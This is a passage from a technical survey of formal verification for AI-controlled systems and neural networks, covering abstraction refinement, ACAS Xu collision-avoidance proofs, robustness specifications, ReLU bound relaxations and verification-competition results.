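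The reply also assumes that people will decide not to use a system with a weak guarantee even when its test results are excellent, which may be hard. In Gracia and Lahijanian's coarsest interval model, the guaranteed probability of success averaged 0.645 over randomly selected starting cells, while the robot succeeded in 99.6% of simulated runs from the same cells.

### Splitting only the cell at fault

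If only a few boundaries matter, there is no need to make every cell smaller. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe an automatic way to find them. It starts with a coarse formal model and uses each spurious counterexample to decide which cell to split. For the braking vehicle, it could go as follows:

1. **Abstract.** Suppose the vehicle starts more than 5 and at most 100 metres away. The formal model has twenty 5-metre cells and the state Collided.
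2. **Check.** A model checker finds a path to a collision, from the cell between 5 and 10 metres to the cell between 0 and 5, and then to Collided.
3. **Replay.** The algorithm follows this path with concrete distances. Vehicles that start between 5 and 10 metres move to between 3 and 8 metres. The ones now in the nearest cell are between 3 and 5 metres away, and their next move takes them to between 1 and 3 metres. None of them collides, so the counterexample is spurious.
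4. **Split.** The replay broke down in the nearest cell. Vehicles reach this cell only at distances above 3 metres, while the false step to Collided comes from distances up to 2 metres, where a move would hit the obstacle. A new boundary must separate the two. The distances between 2 and 3 metres could go on either side, and the rule used by Clarke and colleagues groups them with the shorter distances. This puts the boundary at 3 metres.
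5. **Repeat.** The vehicle now always stops in the cell up to 3 metres, and always moves from the cell between 3 and 5 metres to somewhere between 1 and 3. The model checker finds no path to Collided, and the proof is complete with 21 cells instead of 100.

If the replay had ended in a collision, the algorithm would have reported a real violation and stopped.

The best split, the one that adds the fewest cells, is easy to find here, but Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Their rule for the leftover states is a shortcut that may add more cells than necessary but always removes the spurious counterexample.

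The method was tested on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of hardware description to about 10,600, with roughly 500 registers. Two existing model checkers still failed to verify it. After three refinements, the new method found a bug that nobody had noticed. Because the engineers did the first simplification, the algorithm did not find the whole abstraction on its own.

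Probabilities make refinement harder. A single run can show that a collision is possible, but showing that its probability exceeds 1% may take many runs, each unlikely. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the method to probabilistic models. Finding the smallest counterexample for these models is NP-complete, so this problem also has no known algorithm that is always fast.

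### When refinement never ends

The loop must end if the system has finitely many states, because each split divides a cell into smaller ones, and a cell with only one state can't be split. If the system has infinitely many states, the loop may never end.

Suppose a vehicle leaves a garage in 2-metre steps and adds 1 to a counter at each step. On the way back, it subtracts 1 at each step and stops when the counter reaches 0. It must not hit the back wall, which is just behind its starting point. A coarse formal model that records only whether the counter is above 0 allows the vehicle to take one step out and two steps back. The replay shows that this is impossible, and the algorithm splits a cell to exclude it. The next counterexample has two steps out and three back, and the one after that has three out and four back. If the road has no end, the algorithm may continue indefinitely. The vehicle's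 distance from its starting point in metres is always twice the counter, and this single equation would rule out all of these counterexamples at once.

*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a refinement removes a spurious path of one length but may leave others of different lengths. If the algorithm always takes the shortest counterexample first, it will eventually find a real violation if one exists, as *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves for systems that transform graphs. If the system is safe, the algorithm may never stop.

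No method of splitting cells can solve this for all systems. A hybrid system combines continuous quantities, such as position, with discrete modes, such as driving and stopped. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995) that no algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given state, even within some quite simple classes of systems.

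Such proofs work by building a computer out of continuous quantities. A length of 1/2ⁿ metres can represent the whole number n, so halving the length adds 1 to n and doubling it subtracts 1. Two such lengths, together with modes that control what happens next, are enough to imitate any computer program. If the bad state represents the end of the program, the system can reach it exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program halts. Cells of a fixed width would fail here because 1/2ⁿ is smaller than any given cell once n is large enough.

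The theorem rules out a tool that accepts every hybrid system and always gives a correct answer. It still allows proofs about particular systems, such as the braking vehicle, which is easy to verify. The construction also relies on unlimited precision, which no physical vehicle has.

### Is AI safety verification incomplete in principle?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit on AI safety verification that does not depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes one decision by an AI system as a string x containing the input, output and safety policy, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy.

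Hasan's theorem concerns any sound verifier whose proofs a program can list. Once n is large enough, the verifier cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a program could search the proofs for one of such a statement and print the x in it. The program would need about log n bits to store n, and the rest of its length would be fixed. For large n, it would therefore be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proven claim that no program that short prints x. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity.

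The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. The difficulty comes from K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a given formal system cannot prove such claims once n is large enough, and his result does not involve safety policies. A safety verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose the policy is "stop if the reading is 3 or less", and the readings have a million random digits after the decimal point. Most of these decisions have enormous complexity, but a verifier can certify every compliant one by comparing the reading with 3 and checking the command.

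Hasan recommends that each output come with a proof of compliance that a checker can verify. This is reasonable, but the supposed limit would apply here too. If no fixed verifier could certify complex decisions, no fixed checker could accept valid proofs about all of them.

Turing's result implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. The usual reply is that engineers don't need to verify every possible program. They can design a system so that a proof exists, for instance by adding a simple hand-written rule that overrides the network close to an obstacle. This is a good answer to impossibility theorems, but it leaves open whether systems designed for proof can match the abilities of networks trained for performance alone, which seems to be the more important disagreement.

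### Finding proofs and counting states

AI has greatly reduced the work of finding proofs, but a better prover does not reduce the number of states in a given model. It also cannot prove a statement that is false because the model is too coarse. The model with 5-metre cells has a step to Collided, so "the vehicle never collides" is false there and cannot be proved until someone changes the model.

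AI may help more by finding arguments that do not need cells. For the braking vehicle, such an argument is very short. If d is above 3, the next distance is above 1, and if d is at most 3, d does not change, so a vehicle that starts with d above zero keeps it above zero. This proof covers infinitely many distances and is the same length for a 100-metre road as for a 100-kilometre one. The equation for the garage works in the same way, as do certificates, which are functions over states that can prove safety without a grid. Defenders of the plan for guaranteed safe AI do not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well either, but hope that AI will find proofs that combine several kinds of argument, based on world models that people assemble from smaller parts. Short arguments are harder to find when the braking rule is spread over millions of network weights.

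Better proof search does not supply data either. For their most accurate model of the four-variable robot, Nazeri and colleagues used 25,000 simulated samples for each of nine actions in every cell, or about 182 billion in total. A real robot taking one step per second would need almost 5,800 years to collect that many.

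## Which safety properties can a given formal model express?

A specification can refer only to what the formal model represents. The braking model has one variable, the distance d to the obstacle, so "the vehicle never hits the obstacle" can be written as "d stays above zero". The model doesn't include speed or deceleration, so it can't express "the vehicle never brakes hard enough to hurt a passenger". It also can't express any property involving cyclists. To state such properties, someone has to add the missing variables and describe how they change.

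Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract description can make some specifications easier to state or prove, though its predictions may be less accurate.

### From the network to the street

The boundary of the system determines which variables are available. For the braking vehicle, there are at least three places to draw it.

| Boundary | A property the model can express | What the proof assumes |
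|---|---|---|
| Network alone | For every image in a given set, the reading is at most 3 metres | The set contains the images that matter |
| Closed loop of camera, network, vehicle and obstacle | The vehicle never hits the obstacle | How images depend on distance, how far the vehicle moves, and that the obstacle stays put |
| Closed loop and other road users | The vehicle never hits anyone | All of the above, and how people walk, cycle and drive |

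The property in the first row is about inputs and outputs, and the other two are about outcomes. Each wider boundary allows a property closer to what people care about but adds assumptions that could be false. The proof about the network alone needs few assumptions because it covers only the network's inputs and outputs, so it would hold even if the vehicle had no brakes.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: what the networks output

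The best-studied example of this difference is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

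Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers and 300 units in total.

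In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver that either finds an input violating a property or proves that none exists. They tested ten properties.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
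| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Six properties of one network each | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 false, 1 timed out |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The single false property in the last row revealed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix the discrepancy by retraining.

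The third property covers only a narrow set of encounters, although it sounds like a safety guarantee. The aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, almost exactly head-on, and flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They therefore approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In one second, a strong turn moves an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second only about 26 feet sideways. The system is supposed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without vertical separation. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

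Katz and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice actually avoids collisions.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: where the aircraft go

Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their formal model includes the motion of both aircraft, under generous assumptions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft using the networks also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, gets new advice every second, and follows it instantly and exactly.

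The method works backwards from near collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advice, and whether their vertical separation is changing.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to points on a grid and run the networks on each point. Keep only the states in which the networks give the advice that leads to the near collision.
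4. Go back another second and repeat. If no states remain, this group of near collisions can't happen. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range, there is a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

Rounding makes this system slightly different from the original, so Bak and Tran replayed the counterexamples without it. It usually took them less than a minute to find near collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, an aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when a network advised a turn that took the aircraft back into that path.

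In many of the failures, the intruder was fast and the aircraft following the advice was slow. When Bak and Tran restricted the advised aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When they allowed speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another real near collision, at 964.1 feet per second.

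The successful proof has two limits. It covers the original networks only if the aircraft also rounds their inputs in flight. It also shows only that no near collision occurs at the formal model's checks, which are one second apart. Between checks, two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone, which takes them less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

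Both sets of results are correct because they concern different properties. Each property in the 2017 paper concerns a single run of a network on an input from some region. A near collision results from a sequence of advisories and the flight between them, and this sequence can last more than two minutes. The networks can therefore steer an aircraft into danger even though they satisfy every input-output property that Katz and colleagues proved.

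Developers also evaluate such systems by a third property, the number of near collisions in a large set of simulated encounters with and without the system. A formal model needs a probability distribution over encounters to express this property. A system can do well on this measure and still cause a near collision that would not have happened without it, as with the intruder from behind. Simulations can also miss whole classes of failure. In 150 million random simulations at equal altitude, the fastest aircraft to follow the advice into a near collision was flying at about 452 feet per second, but working backwards produced a case at about 882 feet per second.

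### Deriving the network's property from the outcome

Input-output properties can guarantee outcomes if people choose them for that purpose. The braking vehicle moves 2 metres at a time, so it can hit the obstacle only if it moves when it is 2 metres away or less. It is therefore safe if the reading is at most 3 whenever the true distance is above 0 and at most 2 metres. Readings at 50 metres can be very inaccurate without causing a collision.

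*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this systematically. It starts with a set of rules, called a control envelope, that permits one or more commands in each situation, and a proof that any controller following these rules stays safe indefinitely. The only input-output property the network needs is to choose a permitted command in every state the proof covers. The envelope is then a sound abstraction of the network, so the safety proof applies to the network too.

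They applied the method to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. The analysis covered intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advice. Of the eight cases, one for each previous advisory, two were safe and six were unsafe. In one unsafe case, the network advises the aircraft to climb and then to descend, and a near collision occurs six seconds later.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, propose getting such networks certified on the basis of a different property, agreement with the original lookup table. Working with simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system, they combine a network that reproduces at least 97% of the table with a smaller table that corrects its errors. The combination gives the same output as the original table at every point of a grid. This rules out errors introduced by the network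 at those points, but any dangerous advice in the original table remains. The table may well contain such advice, since Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original proposal for this family of systems was unsafe.

### Local robustness

Most work on verifying networks uses a specification that has even less to do with outcomes. A network f is locally robust at an input x̂ if

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) and f(x̂) have the same label, for every x.

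Here ‖x − x̂‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are, for example as the largest change to any pixel, and ε is a small distance. Researchers became interested in this property after finding that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a network's answer. An attacker could use such changes to hide a pedestrian from a vehicle.

Local robustness is also popular because it is easy to state. The specification needs a network, one image and a distance, but no formal definition of objects such as pedestrians. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) classes it as a geometric property, meaning one that does not refer to what the data mean.

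Robustness does not guarantee that a network's output is correct. A network that always estimates the distance to an obstacle as 10 metres is perfectly robust, but a vehicle relying on it would hit the obstacle. Sometimes a small change to an image should change the answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes that altered what human labellers saw in an image. Networks that were provably robust to those changes still gave the original answer.

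A proof about one image also doesn't cover nearly all the images a vehicle will encounter. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate them with small regions around the training examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that such regions were too small to cover the images in a test set. The available tools can narrow the property further. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checked robustness only around training points because of its verifier's limitations.

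Global robustness doesn't depend on particular examples because it covers every pair of nearby inputs. It is a hyperproperty, so verifying it requires two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks. VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating network properties, can't express it without special tools because it refers to one network at a time. A network that outputs "pedestrian" for some inputs and "no pedestrian" for others will give different labels to nearby inputs on either side of the decision boundary, so one variant of the definition makes an exception for inputs close to the boundary.

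Local robustness can still serve as one step in a longer argument. Suppose the network reads 2 metres for an image taken 2 metres from the obstacle, and a proof shows that small changes to the image raise the reading by less than a metre. The vehicle will then stop for all the altered images. To conclude anything about a collision, someone must also show that the altered images include those the camera takes at that distance.

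### Specifying the whole system

The task of recognising a pedestrian has no formal definition, so Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying what the whole vehicle must do. This leaves the recognition component without an exact specification, but they suggest that a "likely specification" inferred from its behaviour could be enough for testing it. If the vehicle fails, engineers can investigate whether the component was responsible, for instance by checking whether the failure would have happened if the component's output had been different.

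The toolkit described in *VERIFAI* (2019) analyses perception components inside a simulated closed loop against a specification for the whole system. Simulation can find failures this way but can't prove that there are none.

A formal model can include a pedestrian without defining what pedestrians look like. The person who builds the model puts a labelled object at some position, and the specification refers to that position. The proof still relies on an assumption about how the network's output relates to the objects in the model, and whether that assumption holds depends on how well the network recognises pedestrians. This is still an improvement, because the verification result shows which recognition errors matter. For example, a false reading may be harmless at 50 metres but not at 2 metres.

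Considering outcomes made the vehicle's specification simpler, but it greatly complicates the specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, an example that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Whether "take two of these tablets" harms someone depends on their health, what else they are taking and whether they follow the advice. A world model would need facts like these for every subject people ask about. Even with such a model, people would disagree about what counts as harm, for example when a painful treatment gives a patient a few more months to live. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

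The argument for system-level specifications depends on the outcome being easier to define than the component's task. Seshia and colleagues expect this to be true in many if not most cases. It is plausible for moving machines that must avoid collisions, but much less plausible for general-purpose assistants.

One response is to narrow the task. An assistant that only recommends doses could have the specification "never recommend more than the maximum daily dose of any drug for the patient's recorded weight". A formal model can easily express this specification, but the specification is only a proxy for avoiding harm. A system trained to relieve pain could recommend three similar painkillers, each just under its limit, that together could harm the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once a system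 optimises for it. Systems that are better at planning need more accurate specifications.

They also consider logical specifications in which a trained network defines a term such as "harmful". A verifier could then try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice that this second network labels harmful. This would be an input-output property of the two networks, and its value would depend on the labels being right. Proving the labels right would require the formal definition of harm that nobody was able to write.

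## How is a neural network simplified so that something can be proved about it?

A trained network is already a mathematical object, so it does not need a separate formal model, as brakes or traffic do. Its weights describe it completely if we treat computer arithmetic as exact. But proving anything directly from millions of weights is hard. The braking vehicle needs a guarantee such as "for every image taken within 2 metres of the obstacle, the reading is at most 3 metres", and there are too many images to run through the network one by one. Verifiers therefore replace the network with an abstraction that can handle a whole set of inputs at once.

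Most of these networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into 0. If a unit's input is positive for every image in the set being verified, the unit has no effect, and if its input is always negative, the unit can be deleted. Either way, the remaining arithmetic is linear. The difficulty comes from unstable units, whose input may be positive for some images and negative for others.

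### Three answers to the same question

Suppose that for images taken 2 metres from the obstacle, the network computes

reading = 2.8 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where x depends on the image and lies between −1 and 1. Two separate units receive the same x and cancel out, so the reading is always 2.8 and the vehicle stops. Real networks rarely contain two identical units, but they often contain units that respond to similar things and partly cancel.

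The simplest abstraction keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Since x is between −1 and 1, each ReLU is between 0 and 1. Their difference is then between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so the reading is between 1.8 and 3.8. This is a false alarm, because a reading of 3.8 would need x to be 1 in the first unit and 0 or less in the second. The intervals don't record that both units have the same x.

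A more precise abstraction keeps some of the relation between x and each unit's output. Write a for the first unit's output and b for the second's. Three inequalities hold for a, and the same three hold for b:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ (x + 1)/2

On a graph they enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is why this is called the triangle relaxation. From the upper limit on a and the lower limits on b,

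a − b ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x).

The right-hand side is 0 at x = −1, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. So the difference is at most 0.5 and, by symmetry, at least −0.5. This puts the reading between 2.3 and 3.3, a narrower range than before but still too wide to prove that the vehicle stops.

The third approach splits the problem at zero. Both units output 0 when x is 0 or less, and both output x when x is 0 or more, so their difference is 0 in either case. The reading is therefore exactly 2.8, and the proof succeeds.

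The split works only because the verifier records that both outputs equal x. With intervals alone, the second case would again give a difference between −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x into pieces 0.1 wide would also work here, because it limits the difference to 0.1 in either direction. But an image has thousands of inputs, and cutting up the range of each one causes state explosion again.

### How verifiers use these ideas

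All three abstractions are sound because each step keeps every output that the real operation can produce, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

Interval bound propagation applies intervals layer by layer. It takes little more computation than running the network, but it ignores how the outputs of each layer are related, so the intervals tend to widen with depth.

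Using the full triangle for every unit means solving a large optimisation problem for each bound. Two widely used methods, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), are faster because they keep just one straight line above the ReLU and one below it. The lower line is αx, with a slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper limit on the difference becomes the largest value of (x + 1)/2 − αx, which is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. This limit is 1 if the slope is 0 or 1, which is no better than intervals, and 0.5 if the slope is 0.5, which is as good as the triangle. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes.

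Another option is a zonotope, a shape that describes each quantity as a linear formula plus bounded error terms. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes in 2018 to prove properties of image-processing networks automatically. In the example, each unit's output becomes x/2 + 0.25, give or take 0.25. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the x/2 terms but not the errors, so the difference is again between −0.5 and 0.5.

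The best abstraction for a network depends partly on how it was trained, and intervals sometimes beat linear bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compared the two on networks that read a document one word at a time and had been trained to have tight interval bounds. Intervals certified between 38.5% and 59% of documents as robust to synonym replacement, while one linear method certified between 9% and 48%. According to the paper, this was not the best linear method available.

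When the bounds are too loose, verifiers turn to branch-and-bound:

1. Compute bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a real input that violates the property. If there is one, report it.
3. If neither works, pick an unstable unit and split the problem in two, one case with the unit's input at 0 or more and one with it at 0 or less.
4. Repeat for each case. The unit is now linear in both, which usually tightens the bounds on later units too.

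This resembles the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues, except that the verifier splits the behaviour of a unit instead of a stretch of road. The tool α,β-CROWN combines branch-and-bound with optimised linear bounds and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It won the latest edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

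### Exact verification is NP-complete

Each split can double the number of cases. For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, even if the property uses only linear inequalities. This means that probably no method can avoid this kind of growth for every network.

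The proof shows that networks can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which each variable must be set to 0 (false) or 1 (true) so that every clause in a list is true. The clause "A or B or not C" fails only if A and B are 0 and C is 1. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. With one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to 0 only if every clause is true. Other units can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Finding an input that makes all these outputs 0 therefore solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, which no known method is.

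In practice, every verifier must sometimes run out of time or lose precision. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Methods that compute bounds without splitting the problem into cases always finish quickly, but they sometimes return "unknown".

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it implies little about any particular network. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

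### What current verifiers can prove

Each VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 | 100% |
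| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rephrasings gets the right label | 1,080 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold throughout a bounded set of states | 12 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 200 | 80% |
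| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 200 | 61.5% |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much the tools have improved. Some of these problems took days to solve in 2017, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2026, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the organisers choose the images at random.

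Almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the overall rate falls from 94% to 91%. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets exclude images that plain CROWN could already handle, so their rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary images.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved a larger share of its problems. This may be partly because nobody removed the easy VGG-16 problems, and because changing only a few pixels leaves most units stable. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to abstract because they multiply varying quantities together, and the limits on a product are usually looser than the limits on a ReLU. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers,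 and their designers simplified them further to make verification feasible.

Splitting seems to help a tool find many more proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without any splitting, found 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,982. The removed images account for some of this gap, and SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

AI is now good at building verifiers too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second, with 3,108 problems solved.

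#### Verifiers make mistakes

A verifier is itself a complicated program, so its results must be taken on trust unless something else checks them. In the 2025 neural network verification competition, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists 19 incorrect results for NNV when counterexamples are checked with a small numerical tolerance. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may have contributed to these errors.

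Incorrect proofs are harder to spot when no counterexample is known. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's perfect score is rather surprising because it solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems. It may have used a clever method, but the transformer set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would be unlikely to lose points.

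A good remedy would be for verifiers to output proofs that a small independent checker can confirm, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. Some verifiers already do this, and the VNN-COMP organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

#### Training networks to be provable

Engineers can also make verification easier by training the network for it, so that its bounds stay tight. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way. Four of them work on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and each row below gives the average for two of the four:

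| Allowed change to each colour value | Images classified correctly | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 84.5% | 63.2% |
| 8/255 | 57.5% | 35.0% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of these photographs right. Image classifiers designed for proof are still much less accurate, even though the property to be proved is just local robustness to changes that people would barely notice. This gap bears on whether systems designed for proof can match the abilities of networks trained only for performance. The proofs also take a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 images across all six networks, and on 14% for the worst network.

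### Merging units into a smaller network

The methods described so far keep every unit and simplify what it does. In 2020, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz proposed merging units instead, which gives the verifier a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Any upper limit proved for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

Suppose a network has two inputs, p and q, both between 0 and 1, and computes

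ReLU(2p − 3q) + ReLU(p − 2q).

To merge the two units, take the larger of the two weights on each input. This gives 2p − 2q, which is at least as large as both 2p − 3q and p − 2q because p and q are never negative. The merged unit then counts twice, once for each unit it replaces:

2 × ReLU(2p − 2q)

The merged network's output is never less than the original's. Its maximum is 4, at p = 1 and q = 0, so the original's output cannot exceed 4. The original's maximum is actually 3, so if the specification sets a limit of 3.5, the merged network produces a spurious counterexample, and the verifier has to separate the two units again.

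Units that lower the output need the smaller weights instead of the larger ones. In a deep network, a unit may raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so the method first replaces it with copies that each either only raise the output or only lower it.

Merging works best when a network has many units with similar weights, because combining them loses little precision. The most successful tools in VNN-COMP rely on linear bounds with branch-and-bound instead.

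### Proofs based on understanding the network

Merging uses only the weights and ignores what the units are for. Someone who knew how the network solves its task might find a much better simplification. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activity to try to work out which algorithm it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) was the first study to turn this kind of explanation into formal proofs.

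Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of transformers whose task was to output the largest of K numbers. Each transformer had a single layer containing only attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the output. Accuracy here means the share of all possible inputs for which the answer is right, so the bound, unlike local robustness, is a claim about the network's whole behaviour.

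A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but soon requires too much computation. If an input consists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies that total by 64.

Shorter proofs use the algorithm the network has learned, which is to give most of its attention to the largest number and copy that number to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately. For attention, it can compare the largest number with the smaller numbers most likely to draw attention away from it, without listing every complete input. If the proof can consider numbers three at a time, there are 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. Even shorter proofs replace the network's tables of weights with simple patterns and put a limit on the difference between the patterns and the actual weights.

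Here the length of a proof means the amount of computation needed to check it. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, so a network that is almost always right might have a much lower proven accuracy. But a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound, and more understanding made shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues call the evidence for this preliminary. They also suggest using the bounds to test explanations, since an explanation that sounds convincing but leads to a poor bound has probably missed something about how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging such explanations, uses this idea to measure both their accuracy and their simplicity.

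The study used a toy task and networks that lacked several standard components of language models. Gross and colleagues could shorten the part of the proof about copying only a little, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the approach to small networks trained on group operations, which generalise addition and multiplication. These networks are still far from practical systems.

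### What stands in the way of larger networks

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights perfectly, and the leftover differences look like random noise. Without a description of that noise, a proof must cover the worst case. For example, if 100 leftover terms are each 0.1 in size, with random signs, their sum will typically be around 1 in size, but without information about the signs a proof must allow for 10. The next layer starts from this inflated bound and adds its own error. Intervals have the same weakness when they allow two identical units to take different values.

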